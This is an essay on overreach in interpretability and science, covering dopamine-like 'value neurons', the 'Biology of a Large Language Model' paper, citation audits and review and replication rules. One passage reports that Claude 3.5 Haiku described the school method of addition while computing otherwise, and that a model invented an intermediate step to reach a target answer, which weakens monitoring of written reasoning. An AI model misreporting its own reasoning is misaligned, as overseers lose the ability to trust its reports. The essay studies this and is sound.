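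A direction can pass a comparison with random directions and still not represent what its name suggests. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) examined a direction in another small Qwen model that earlier researchers had linked to good and bad outcomes. Intervening on it reduced a measured difference in the model's behaviour by 1.8% before reinforcement learning on a maze game and by 19.3% afterwards. The later effect was clearly larger than that of a random intervention. Yet activity along the direction still depended on the wording used to report the outcome, which should not have mattered if the direction represented only the outcome's value.

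### The comparison with dopamine

The analogy has a definite basis in neuroscience. Many dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse, which is the pattern of a TD error. Neuroscientists think this signal also drives learning by changing the connections that led to the reward.

A mouse experiment tested this second part. The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* describes how Uchida and colleagues let mice smell an odour and, instead of giving them water, used light to stimulate the ends of their dopamine neurons in a region involved in reward learning. Over time, certain neurons in that region responded more strongly to the odour, so learning followed a dopamine signal that the researchers had supplied themselves.

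Xu and colleagues did not test anything comparable. They read the activity of dopamine neurons in models whose weights did not change, so that kind of learning could not occur. Even in ordinary training, a separate algorithm calculates the weight changes, and activations have no known way to direct them as dopamine is thought to do in the brain. A model can still learn from examples within a single conversation, so researchers could test for a looser likeness. They could raise a dopamine neuron's activity after the model makes one of several equally good choices, then check whether it makes that choice more often later in the same text.

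The evidence that the coordinates track the TD error is also modest. Across all layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, the average rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the TD error was 0.281, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was lower with every other threshold the team tried. The clearest pictures come from a single coordinate, number 1,517 in layer 5 of a larger Qwen model, which peaks when the model reaches a key step and dips when the model makes a mistake. Among thousands of coordinates, a few will match such a pattern by chance in any one example, but this one was also selected on a second set of problems.

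The dopamine probe is useful in practice, whatever its name. When the team used it to choose between possible next steps on GSM8K, accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 90.7% for ordinary generation and 92.8% for an existing method of scoring steps. This is good evidence that the hidden state contains information about progress, but not that the model itself uses this information, because an outside program read the scores and chose the steps.

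The word "subsystem" implies that the neurons are organised in a particular way. To support this, the team removed the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers and found that coordinate 1,517 lost its usual peaks and dips, whereas removing a random 20% changed little. But removing value neurons may disrupt the model so much that most later activity changes. To rule this out, the team would need to show that coordinates unrelated to the TD error keep their usual patterns after the removal, and that an equally harmful control ablation does not change coordinate 1,517's activity.

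The names "success-predicting coordinates" and "progress-predicting coordinates" would be less memorable, but they would describe the findings without implying that the model experiences reward or that it learns from the coordinates.

### How the claims changed between versions

The paper's wording became more cautious between versions. An earlier version concluded that value neurons represent the model's expectation of value, and that the subsystem was highly consistent across tasks, layers, model sizes and designs. It said its plots revealed the existence of dopamine neurons, but acknowledged that the evidence came mainly from case studies. The later version adds the rank correlations, more controls and a paragraph on the limits of the analogy, which explains that supervised probes selected the coordinates and that the analogy doesn't establish "a biological correspondence".

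The later version's section on the ablation experiments describes their results fairly. Its heading says only that value neurons "might be Reward-Related", and its text calls the experiments preliminary insights rather than conclusive causal evidence and names the two confounds. But the abstract still claims "causal evidence that they encode reward-related information". The ablations are causal evidence only that the coordinates matter for mathematics, and the evidence about what those coordinates encode comes from the probes.

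In their list of limitations, Xu and colleagues name the two confounds and then thank Nell Watson for an independent preregistered replication. They say it improved their understanding of the results, but don't describe its findings there. Neither the confounds nor the replication appears in the abstract.

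## Checking how later papers and the press report a finding

Many people know a study only from its abstract or another paper's summary, so they can easily miss limits that the researchers stated elsewhere. A citation audit measures how often this leads to errors. The auditors choose some studies, collect later papers that cite them, and compare what each paper attributes to a study with what the study showed.

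### The audit of the forest papers

Karst, Jones and Hoeksema checked how later papers cited 18 influential field studies of common mycorrhizal networks. They examined 593 papers citing studies of network structure, such as maps of which trees share a fungus, and 1,083 citing studies of function, such as tests of whether carbon moves from tree to tree. They classed a citation as unsupported if the study had not shown what the later paper cited it for, or if the result had an untested alternative explanation.

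The share of unsupported citations rose to about 25% for structure and almost 50% for function. Some of these citations were in the three ecologists' own earlier papers. They write that "we scientists, probably without intent, have become vectors for unsubstantiated claims" (quoted in ScienceAlert's *Does a vast network of fungi connect forests?*).

The share grew by a factor of 1.032 a year for structure and 1.047 a year for function. These sound like small increases, but over 25 years they compound:

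1.032²⁵ ≈ 2.2 and 1.047²⁵ ≈ 3.2

The final shares imply that about 11% of structure citations and 16% of function citations would have been unsupported at the start. ScienceAlert reported that the percentage had doubled in 25 years, which is about right for structure but too low for function. The growth factors describe only the period studied. Growth of 4.7% a year can't continue, because it would take a share of 50% past 100% in about 15 years.

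The figure for function probably depends heavily on the second part of the definition. Almost every field study of carbon transfer has a rival explanation, because carbon can also travel through soil. Someone who thinks the researchers had good reasons to favour the fungal route would accept some of the citations that Karst's team counted as unsupported. Separate totals for "the study didn't show this" and "the study didn't rule out another explanation" would show how much of the 50% is open to this disagreement.

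### Objections to the audit

Simard, Ryan and Perry argue in *Response to questions about common mycorrhizal networks* that Karst's team chose the audit's 18 studies subjectively, for instance by leaving out research on nurse trees. The objection matters little for an audit, because other studies' findings don't affect whether later authors described these 18 correctly.

The shares of 25% and 50% come from influential studies and may be too high for less famous ones. Influential studies probably owe some of their influence to striking results, which authors may describe more loosely than dull ones.

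Critics also object that the criteria for identifying bias were unclear. This objection is more serious, because people can reasonably disagree about what a sentence claims and whether a study supports it. Critics could test the criteria by coding a random sample of the same citations.

Simard, Ryan and Perry also object that Karst's team counted each year of a study's citation record separately, which turned 18 studies into a sample of 273 and made the statistical tests more powerful. Measuring a trend does require yearly figures, but these 273 are not independent pieces of evidence. If authors copy one another's descriptions, a mistake made in one year will tend to recur in the next. An analysis that ignored this would make the trend look more certain than it is, although it would have much less effect on the estimated shares.

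Simard, Ryan and Perry also argue that Karst's team failed to adjust for the growth of the literature. This objection fails because the team used the percentage of each year's citations that were unsupported. If 10 of 100 citations are unsupported in one year and 30 of 300 are unsupported ten years later, the number has tripled but the percentage is still 10%. Growth doesn't by itself make the percentages rise, though it can affect their precision, since the percentage in a year with two citations can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

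Finally, they correctly point out that citation bias would not invalidate the evidence that CMNs exist and affect trees. A citation audit shows whether authors describe the evidence accurately, and people can cite poor evidence for a claim that later turns out to be true.

### How a medical hypothesis became a fact

Karst's team started with particular studies and followed their citations forward. An auditor can also start with a claim and collect every paper that discusses it, to see which evidence authors ignore. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, did this for a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres.

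Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the relevant molecules, with 675 citations between them on this point. Ten of the papers reported the data that mattered most. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and two of those probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of these, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total and found no affected fibres in 28 of them. The other seven each had five or fewer affected fibres, in biopsy sections that typically contain thousands of fibres.

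The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers, or about 50 each, while the six critical papers received about two each. The laboratory that wrote the supportive papers also wrote two of the critical ones, so dislike of a rival laboratory can't explain the difference. Its members cited other data papers on β amyloid 104 times but never cited their own critical papers.

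Greenberg gave names to several ways in which citations went wrong:

- Citation bias is the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim.
- Amplification is the spread of a claim through reviews and other papers that contain no data on it.
- Citation diversion is citing a paper but changing its meaning. One team found no β amyloid in three of five patients and a few affected fibres in the other two, and three later papers cited this as confirmation.
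- Citation transmutation turns a hypothesis into a fact through citation alone. One paper said that certain deposits "may represent early changes", and a later one cited it for the statement that the deposits come first.
- A dead-end citation leads to a paper that doesn't discuss the point at all. Of 37 citations about whether β amyloid appears before other abnormalities, nine were of this kind.

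Greenberg also counted citation paths, which are chains of citations linking one paper to another. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold and the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Paths multiply quickly even in a healthy literature. If 20 papers cite a review that cites five data papers, those 25 citations create 100 two-step paths. The growth in paths is therefore less informative than the fact that 95% of them ran through four reviews by one research group. Anyone who relied on those reviews would probably not have learned of the critical data.

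The errors also appeared in funding applications. Greenberg obtained nine successful grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health that discussed the claim, and eight contained citation bias or an invented fact. The agency released these nine out of 27 he had requested, and they seemed to be the most relevant, so they don't show how common such errors are in grant proposals generally.

The study relies on Greenberg's reading of the papers, though a colleague checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of them, including all those with primary data. A few disputed readings couldn't explain the difference between about 50 citations and about two. Because the study covers a single claim, it doesn't show how common such distortions are in medicine.

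All of this can happen without dishonesty. In the lecture *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, Dorothy Bishop describes giving talks that regularly cited three twin studies that found a strong genetic contribution to children's language disorders. While writing a review, Bishop realised that the talks had omitted a fourth study with very different results for a year or two. Bishop knew the study well and had collaborated with its authors, but found it hard to remember a result that didn't fit.

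Authors also cite papers they know only from someone else's summary. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research* describes cases in which authors learn about a study from an intermediate paper but cite only the original. A mistake in the intermediate paper can then spread while each new citation looks like independent confirmation.

### What the "Biology" paper found

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* is a good subject for a similar check because it has a memorable metaphor, received a lot of attention and states its limits clearly. Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

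The team first trained a second network to stand in for the parts of the model that contain its neurons. This replacement has 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. For each prompt, the team copied the original model's attention patterns and added error terms for whatever the replacement got wrong. They then calculated how strongly the active features affected one another and the output, removed the weak links and grouped similar features by hand. The result is an attribution graph, which the team treats as a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, they strengthened or suppressed the features in the original model and observed the effects.

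Their best-known example is a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. In another test, the team steered the model towards ending the line with "green", which worked only at the line break. The team also added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the chosen word in 70% of cases.

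This is good evidence that the model can choose a rhyme in advance and write towards it. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They suggest that the replacement network may lack features for some planned words, or that the model may not always plan. We can't use the 70% figure to decide between these explanations, because the researchers supplied the plan themselves in that experiment.

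The paper has limits beyond its success rate of about a quarter of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs" and "undoubtedly a biased sample", shaped by what their tools can detect. They named the features before measuring the interventions' effects, a useful safeguard. However, their method guarantees that some effects inside the model will match the graph, so they regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. They also believe they found mechanisms that nobody would have guessed, but call this a subjective judgement because they did not preregister hypotheses or make a blinded comparison.

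They are especially cautious about safety. They write that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only modest evidence that it was safe, because their methods could easily have missed a problem.

### How other people retold it

One news item was headlined *Anthropic researchers uncover AI's ability to plan ahead and reason*. Its text names Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the headline attributes the ability to AI in general. Even for this model, the researchers found evidence of planning in about half of the poems they examined.

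The Alignment Forum page for *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's own post about the research, states that Claude "decides on the word that the line should end with" and then works out the sentence. This is a fair description of the "rabbit" example, but as a general account of how the model writes poetry, it leaves out the half of the poems in which the researchers found no planned word.

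The newsletter The Sequence said this paper and its companion on methods provide "rigorous evidence" of multistep planning. That is not much stronger than the paper's own wording, since Lindsey and colleagues call their evidence for planning "compelling". Readers are more likely to misjudge how often the model plans than whether it ever does.

A set of study notes on the website *Seven Mental* includes the figure of about 25% of prompts, which many short summaries would leave out. But the notes are wrong, in a subtle way, about how the model answers a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. According to the notes, the model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin and does not simply look up the answer. Lindsey and colleagues did find this two-step route. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence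 that the middle step matters. But they also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, and concluded that the model uses this shortcut alongside two-step reasoning.

Some later reports describe a finding more cautiously than the original paper does. The team gave the model prompts in English, French and Chinese that asked for the opposite of "small", and reported "very similar circuits" in the three languages. Of the 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three of the simplified graphs. Willison (2025) wrote that the similarity was "hinting at" a degree of generalisation, which fits those numbers well.

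These examples show which mistakes people make, but not how often they make them, because the retellings are few and weren't chosen at random. They also come from journalism and the web, so they don't show how scientists cite the paper. Interpretability papers can contain unsupported citations too. For example, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* overstates the theorem by Sutter's team.

### From "as if" to "as"

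In January 2026, MIT Technology Review published a feature about "new biologists" who study language models as if they were living things. A later item based on it had the headline *Scientists Now Studying AI as a Novel Biological Organism*. The item's text still compares models to biological systems and mentions analogies, but the headline omits the "as if", so someone who sees only the headline reads a claim about what AI is instead of a description of a research method.

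The same item compares reading a model's written reasoning to "listening to the inner monologue of an actual person". A result in the "Biology" paper gives a reason to doubt the comparison. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one group of features computed an approximate sum, near 92, and another computed the last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

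That explanation came after the answer, but researchers who monitor models usually read what a model writes before it answers. Lindsey and colleagues found a mismatch there too, when a model started from a target answer and worked backwards to invent an intermediate step. Written reasoning can still help researchers catch misbehaviour, even if it isn't a faithful record of the computation. An OpenAI researcher quoted in the item calls the method "pretty wildly successful" at this.

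*Interpretability through two lenses* describes the idea that language models are grown rather than engineered as a trope among interpretability researchers. Journalists did not invent the biological comparison, so an audit of press coverage alone would miss where the wording came from.

### Measuring human-like wording

Researchers have measured a related kind of language on a large scale. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *ANTHROSCORE*, estimated how far a sentence presents a piece of technology as human. Their program hides the word for the technology, such as "model" or "system", and asks a language model which pronoun would fit in the gap. The score is

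A = log [P(human pronoun, such as "he" or "she") / P(non-human pronoun, such as "it")]

A score of 0 means the two kinds of pronoun are equally likely, and a score of 1 means a human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely. "The model struggles with long texts" would tend to score higher than "the model's performance is poor on long texts".

The team applied this measure to the abstracts of about 600,000 papers in computer science and statistics from 2007 to 2023, and to 13,719 news headlines (with their opening lines) about 8,436 of those papers. Average scores in the papers rose over the period. The headlines scored higher than the abstracts overall and in each of the ten largest fields, even when the team considered only the papers that the news articles cited. This rules out that journalists had simply picked the papers with the most human-like wording.

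Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, extended the work to 158,847 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024. The share of abstracts with at least one sentence scoring above 0 rose from 34% to 40% in two years, and from just over 40% to 48% among papers on large language models. In a separate collection of language-processing papers, interpretability was among the subfields with the highest rates, along with ethics and dialogue systems.

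Counting abstracts this way is easy to understand, but longer abstracts have more chances to qualify. If each sentence about a model has a 5% chance of scoring above 0, an abstract with eight such sentences would qualify 34% of the time (1 − 0.95⁸), and one with ten would qualify 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Two extra sentences per abstract could produce the whole increase without any change in how people write. The earlier study is some evidence against this explanation, because it used average scores per sentence and also found a rise.

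A high score is also poor evidence of a false claim. Cheng and colleagues list "learn", "achieve" and "need" among the verbs typical of high-scoring sentences, and all three are ordinary in technical writing. One of their high-scoring examples states that large language models "don't actually think". The measure isn't designed to detect most biological metaphors. The usual pronoun for an organ or a fungus is "it", so a sentence about a model's anatomy might score very low. AnthroScore can show where human-like wording is becoming more common, but somebody still has to check the sentences against the evidence.

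### How to audit interpretability citations

An audit of interpretability research could combine the approaches of Karst's team and Greenberg. Before reading any later papers, the auditors would choose several findings, including some obscure ones, and write down what each original study showed and which limits its authors stated. That way, the wording of later papers could not influence the standard used to judge them.

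They would then list all the papers that cite each finding and draw a random sample. This is harder than usual in interpretability research, because researchers publish important work on company websites and forums, which citation databases may not cover well. Papers can also change after publication, as the paper by Heap's team did, so auditors need to check each citation against the version the citing author could have read.

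To avoid giving extra weight to papers that cite a finding many times, the auditors could take one statement at random from each paper. They would then put every statement into a category. These invented statements about the "Biology" paper show how the categories might work:

| Category | Invented statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Researchers found signs of planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined | It matches the finding and keeps the limit |
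| Too general | Language models plan their rhymes | The team tested planning in one model |
| Ignores a rival explanation | Claude 3.5 Haiku plans only half of its poems | The replacement network may have missed some plans |
| Hypothesis stated as fact | Features are known to be the basic units of language models | The team proposed this as a hypothesis |
| Not in the paper | GPT-4 plans rhymes in the same way | The team did not study GPT-4 |
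| Nothing to check | Recent research has traced circuits in language models | It doesn't attribute a particular result to the paper |

The auditors would leave out statements in the last category when calculating percentages. Otherwise, a paper that people often mention in passing would seem to have a better record than one they cite for specific results.

Two people should code every statement independently, without seeing the author, journal or date. Coders who expect citations to get worse over time may judge recent ones more harshly if they can see the date. When Cheng and colleagues checked their automatic scores, two members of the team similarly labelled 400 sentences without seeing the scores. After two rounds of labelling, their agreement reached 0.87, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. An audit should also report agreement from the first round, because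 discussion between coders tends to increase agreement.

That scale is Cohen's kappa. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two coders judge 200 statements:

| | Coder B: unsupported | Coder B: supported |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: unsupported | 40 | 10 |
| Coder A: supported | 12 | 138 |

They agree on 178 statements, or 89%. Much of this could be luck, since both coders call most statements supported. Coder A calls 25% unsupported and coder B 26%, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.25 × 0.26 + 0.75 × 0.74 = 62%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

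κ = (0.89 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.71

Suppose that a third person settles the 22 disagreements and decides that ten of those statements are unsupported. The total is then 50 out of 200, or 25%. The approximate 95% interval for a share p in a sample of n is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.25 ± 0.06

or roughly 19% to 31%. This covers only the luck of which statements entered the sample. If the third person had sided with the more lenient coder every time, the share would have been 20%, and siding with the stricter one would have made it 31%. In this example, the coders' judgement therefore matters about as much as the sampling, and an audit that reported only the first interval would look more precise than it was.

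Measuring a trend takes more data. If 10% of 200 earlier statements and 25% of 200 later ones were unsupported, the 95% confidence interval for the increase would run from about 8 to 22 percentage points. With the same percentages but only 40 statements in each group, it would run from about −1 to 31, and the auditors could not tell whether citations had become less accurate.

A random sample of citations to one paper can't show which contrary results authors leave out. To find those omissions, the auditors would follow Greenberg and choose a claim, such as that high explanation scores show that sparse autoencoders have found what a model learned. They would collect the studies that bear on it and compare how often people cite each one. Heap's team found that these scores can be similar for trained and randomised networks, so the auditors could count how many later papers rely on the scores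 without mentioning that result.

Auditors should code a press article's headline separately from its text. For the item about AI as a "novel biological organism", they would code the text as accurate on this point and the headline as an error.

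## Reviewing and replication rules, and what each would catch

A citation audit finds errors only after they have spread. Reviewers could catch some of them before publication, and other teams could catch more by testing results soon afterwards. Different kinds of overreach call for different rules:

| Overreach | Example | Rule that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The wording goes beyond the experiment | Ablations that lower mathematics scores become evidence of what neurons encode | A table of claims and evidence |
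| Training gets credit for what an untrained network also has | High explanation scores for sparse autoencoders | Randomised baselines |
| A result from one model becomes a claim about all models | "Language models plan their rhymes" | Several seeds and model families |
| The name follows the result | Researchers rename a feature after seeing what its removal does | Labels fixed before interventions |
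| The best cases pass for typical ones | Attribution graphs that gave insight for a quarter of prompts | Reporting of failed cases |
| A citation doesn't support the sentence | Papers that cite a negative β amyloid result as confirmation | Reviewers who check cited claims |
| Researchers choose the analysis that gives a positive result | Brain-imaging studies with uncorrected thresholds | Registered reports |
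| The result depends on one team's choices | Grid cells in a few successful networks | Independent replications beside the original |
| Later authors never hear of contrary evidence | The critical β amyloid papers, with about two citations each | A place for refutations |

### What authors would have to report

Authors fill in a table of claims and evidence, listing each claim in their abstract, the experiment behind it, the models they tested and the main rival explanation still open. The reviewer checks, row by row, whether the experiment supports the wording. In the paper on value neurons, one row would have shown that the ablations don't support the abstract's claim about what the neurons encode. The table takes up about a page. It misses any rival explanation that neither the authors nor the reviewer has thought of.

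Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), a journal with open reviews, already judges papers mainly on whether accurate and convincing evidence supports their claims. TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* also require that the findings interest some of the journal's readers. Reviewers may not reject a paper because its method isn't novel or doesn't set a record. If the evidence falls short of a claim, authors can run more experiments or scale back the claim.

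That last option suits interpretability well, because the easiest way to fix overreach is often to change the wording. But TMLR reviewers give a single yes or no, with an explanation, on whether the evidence supports the claims, so one inflated claim among five sound ones could easily get through. With a table of claims, the reviewer could judge each one separately.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has authors fill in a checklist. The 2026 template asks whether the claims in the abstract and introduction match the results and reflect how far those results should generalise. The organisers reject papers that omit the checklist, but answering "no" is generally not grounds for rejection. They also promise that reviewers will not penalise honesty about limitations, which removes one reason to hide them. However, authors should state important limitations in the "abstract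 and/or introduction", so they can still leave them out of the abstract, which is all that many people read.

With a randomised baseline, authors also report the score for networks that have learned nothing, and the reviewer checks that they credit training only with the difference. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that authors always state their null cases, uncertainty and the scope of their claims. These checks can take little compute, though sparse autoencoders are the exception. Some null cases, such as randomly rotating the activations at one layer, need at most one extra run of the network, and researchers can estimate uncertainty from stored activations.

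This rule misses artefacts that occur only in trained networks, such as the apparent variable for carrying the one in Llama. Authors can also satisfy it with a null case that is too easy to beat, so the reviewer has to check that the null case fits the claim.

The 2026 *Call for Papers* for BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, announced a special track for short papers that reproduce established interpretability results. It encouraged random baselines, effect sizes and tests on other models and datasets in these papers. The organisers set no such expectation for ordinary submissions, where most new findings would appear.

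Testing several seeds and model families guards against generalising from one network. A small calculation shows how far a few seeds can take a claim. If a pattern appears in all n training runs, the lowest share of runs in which it could plausibly appear, at 95% confidence, is

0.05^(1/n)

The "body plan" appeared in all four models in the embryology study, but the data are compatible with its appearing in only 47% of all training runs. Finding it in ten out of ten runs would raise that lower limit to 74%, and raising it to 95% would take 59 runs that all showed it. In its guide to the checklist, NeurIPS asks authors to say which source of variation their error bars cover. A reviewer should check the answer carefully, because error bars calculated over test questions don't show what another training run would produce.

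Retraining a tiny model takes little compute, but nobody will retrain a frontier model ten times for a reviewer. Testing other model families is often easier because companies have released many trained models. But an artefact of the method can recur in every seed and every family. Fujisawa and Kondo's crosscoder features recurred across seeds but had no detectable task-specific effect.

Authors can fix labels before interventions by saving a dated file that lists each feature's name and what should happen when they change it. The reviewer compares the file with the paper. Hu and colleagues suggest that a useful prediction includes where and when the effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay much the same. Lindsey and colleagues named their features before measuring the effects of interventions, so the rule is practical even in a large exploratory project.

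Researchers who find that a label was wrong can still change it, as long as they test the new one on fresh prompts. The rule can miss a wrong label that leads to the same prediction as the right one. For example, researchers who label a neuron "expected success" and researchers who label it "mathematical notation" would both predict that removing it will harm the model's performance on mathematics.

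For failed cases, the reviewer checks whether the paper says how many prompts, features or models were tried and how many gave the reported result. A paper can give these counts in one sentence and put the failures in an appendix. NeurIPS currently asks for less, namely that authors disclose whether the whole project used more computing power than the experiments in the paper, for instance on failed attempts. From that disclosure, a reader can guess that there were failures, but not what they were.

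In 2026, NeurIPS also let authors submit a paper as a "Negative Results" contribution, but the result had to be surprising and change how people approach an important question. A prompt for which an attribution graph gave no insight would not qualify, so the original paper needs to report such failures. Even a strict reporting rule would miss attempts that nobody recorded, and the failure count would depend on what the authors call a success.

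### Checking what a paper cites

Reviewers rarely have time to open a paper's references, but they could check a few at random. If a quarter of a paper's citations are unsupported, as in the audit of studies citing the structure of forest networks, a check of five will find at least one with probability

1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 76%

If only a tenth of the citations are unsupported, the probability of catching one falls to 41%. Spot checks are therefore better at catching papers with many unsupported citations than papers with only one. Reviewers would do better to start with the citations the main argument depends on.

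The rule would take considerable reviewer time. NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, so if one reviewer per paper made five checks of 20 minutes each, the checks would have taken about 45,000 hours. A conference could avoid most of this work by checking only the papers it was about to accept.

Checking a paper's citations can't reveal missing ones, such as those to the six critical β amyloid papers. Asking authors to name the strongest published evidence against their main claim would help, but only if they know of that evidence and the reviewer notices an evasive answer.

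### Deciding on the analysis before seeing the results

In a registered report, authors submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect data. Reviewers judge the plan, and the journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as the authors follow the plan. This removes the incentive for authors to search for an analysis that gives a publishable result, and for editors to prefer exciting findings.

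Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers, looking at the first hypothesis in each. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The figure of 96% is suspicious even without the comparison. A study's power is the probability that it detects an effect that exists. At 80% power, only 80% of studies would give positive results even if every hypothesis were true. To reach 96% honestly, psychologists would need almost perfect power, and nearly all the hypotheses they test would have to be true. Unpublished failures and flexible analyses are more likely explanations.

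The comparison doesn't show that registration caused the whole difference. Researchers may choose the format for riskier hypotheses, and many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies whose findings may have been in doubt. A lower share of positive results also doesn't prove that the positive ones are true. Still, the gap is so large that selective reporting probably explains much of it.

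Researchers can analyse the same brain-imaging data in many ways and reach different conclusions. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) asked 70 teams to test the same nine hypotheses on the same scans, taken from 108 people as they decided whether to accept gambles. No two teams analysed the data in the same way. The share of teams reporting a significant result was 84% for one hypothesis, about 6% for three others, and between 21% and 37% for the remaining five. On average, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority.

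These teams could disagree without any of them being dishonest or careless. But a researcher who tried several analyses and reported the best would be much more likely to report a significant result. If 30% of reasonable analyses give a significant result, and the analyses are independent, someone who tries five will find at least one 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Real analyses of one dataset overlap, so the true figure would be lower.

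The study is direct evidence of the problem but only indirect evidence for any solution. Registration would fix one analysis in advance, but the many-teams result suggests that this analysis might still be unrepresentative. Reporting several reasonable analyses deals with that better. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined the teams' statistical maps, they found substantial agreement about which brain regions were active, so the disagreement came partly from how teams turned similar maps into yes-or-no answers.

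Interpretability researchers also choose which layer to study, what to replace an ablated activation with, how large to make the sparse autoencoder and which score to report. Registered reports would suit an already precise claim, such as that removing value neurons harms mathematical performance more than an equally disruptive control does. Reviewers would check the controls while researchers could still change them. But this would delay the experiment by weeks or months, during which a new model may replace the one being studied.

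Registration has a loophole that matters more in interpretability than in brain imaging. A probing experiment on a public model may take an hour, so researchers could run it privately, see the result and then "register" the plan. Reviewers could close this loophole by requiring the final test to use something that didn't exist at registration, such as a new training run or prompts written by somebody else.

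### How much a replication adds

A replication tests a finding again with new data, models or methods. How much it helps depends on whether the second test can go wrong in the same way as the first. The following calculation uses assumptions chosen for illustration, not estimates for interpretability:

- Researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10% are true.
- Power is 80%.
- A sound method gives a false positive for 5% of the false hypotheses.
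- Other researchers replicate every positive finding, with the same power.

Of the 100 true hypotheses, 80 give positive results. So do 45 of the 900 false ones. The share of positive findings that are true is therefore

80 / (80 + 45) = 64%

Independent replication confirms 80% of the 80 true findings, or 64, but only 5% of the 45 false ones, or about two. The share of confirmed findings that are true rises to 97%.

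Now suppose that the method is flawed and gives false positives for 30% of the false hypotheses, perhaps because it finds the same pattern in random networks. The outcome of a replication then depends on its method:

| Stage | True findings | False findings | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound method, one study | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| Sound method, after independent replication | 64 | 2.25 | 97% |
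| Flawed method, one study | 80 | 270 | 23% |
| Flawed method, after repeating the same method | 64 | 270 | 19% |
| Flawed method, after replication by a different, sound method | 64 | 13.5 | 83% |

Repeating a flawed method doesn't expose its artefacts, because they occur every time. The share of true effects is even slightly lower among the results that replicate than among the original results, since some true effects fail to appear in the new data while all the artefacts return. A successful replication can therefore make people more confident in a result without good reason.

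The result depends heavily on the first assumption. If half of the hypotheses were true, about 94% of the sound method's positive findings would be correct even without replication. Nobody knows what share of hypotheses in interpretability are true, and it probably differs between a well-motivated test of one circuit and a search through thousands of features.

A reviewer of a replication should first ask what the two teams shared. If both used the same software, sparse autoencoder and score, their agreement shows mainly that the original team reported its work accurately. The reviewer should also check whether the replicators stated in advance what would count as success. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* gives an example of what can otherwise go wrong. Two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third found that both were partly right but that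 their methods differed too much to compare directly.

The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish much of their work, offers a good example of how to publish replications alongside the original. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) examines how small networks represent more features than they have neurons. The team invited outside researchers to comment and published their comments, including replications, with the paper, so readers can see at once that others have repeated the finding. A later replication of the group's work on sparse autoencoders also found a pattern, shared across random seeds, that the replicator could not explain.

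One weakness of this arrangement is that the original authors choose whom to invite. They may not invite their harshest critics, and the researchers they do invite may hesitate to publish a damaging result on the authors' own page. Having an editor pick the replicators would solve this, but the editor would need to offer them money or credit, because a careful replication can take as long as the original experiment.

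BlackboxNLP tried to attract more volunteers with a reproducibility challenge in 2026. Participants could strengthen a published paper's baselines, remove parts of its method to see which ones mattered, test it on other models or languages, or change its measure of success. In terms of the calculation, stronger baselines are the most likely to expose a flawed method, while experiments with the original code may inherit the flaw. The organisers welcomed negative results but described the aim as enriching earlier work rather than questioning its validity. That may encourage people to take part, but the validity of earlier work sometimes needs to be questioned.

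A replication can also test a method without testing a finding made with it. Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graphs rely on a replacement network called a cross-layer transcoder. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied this tool to a task that earlier researchers had studied in GPT-2, completing a span of years with a later year. Goodfire concluded that the tool can find interesting structure, but noticed some differences from the mechanism in the earlier study. This is useful evidence about the method, but it doesn't test Lindsey and colleagues' finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes.

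### A place for refutations

Even a careful refutation may reach few people. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that machine learning conferences should have a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Unlike journals, the largest conferences generally cannot withdraw a flawed paper or attach a correction to it. Critics therefore turn to blogs, social media or smaller venues. One published critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network) has 2% as many citations as the original.

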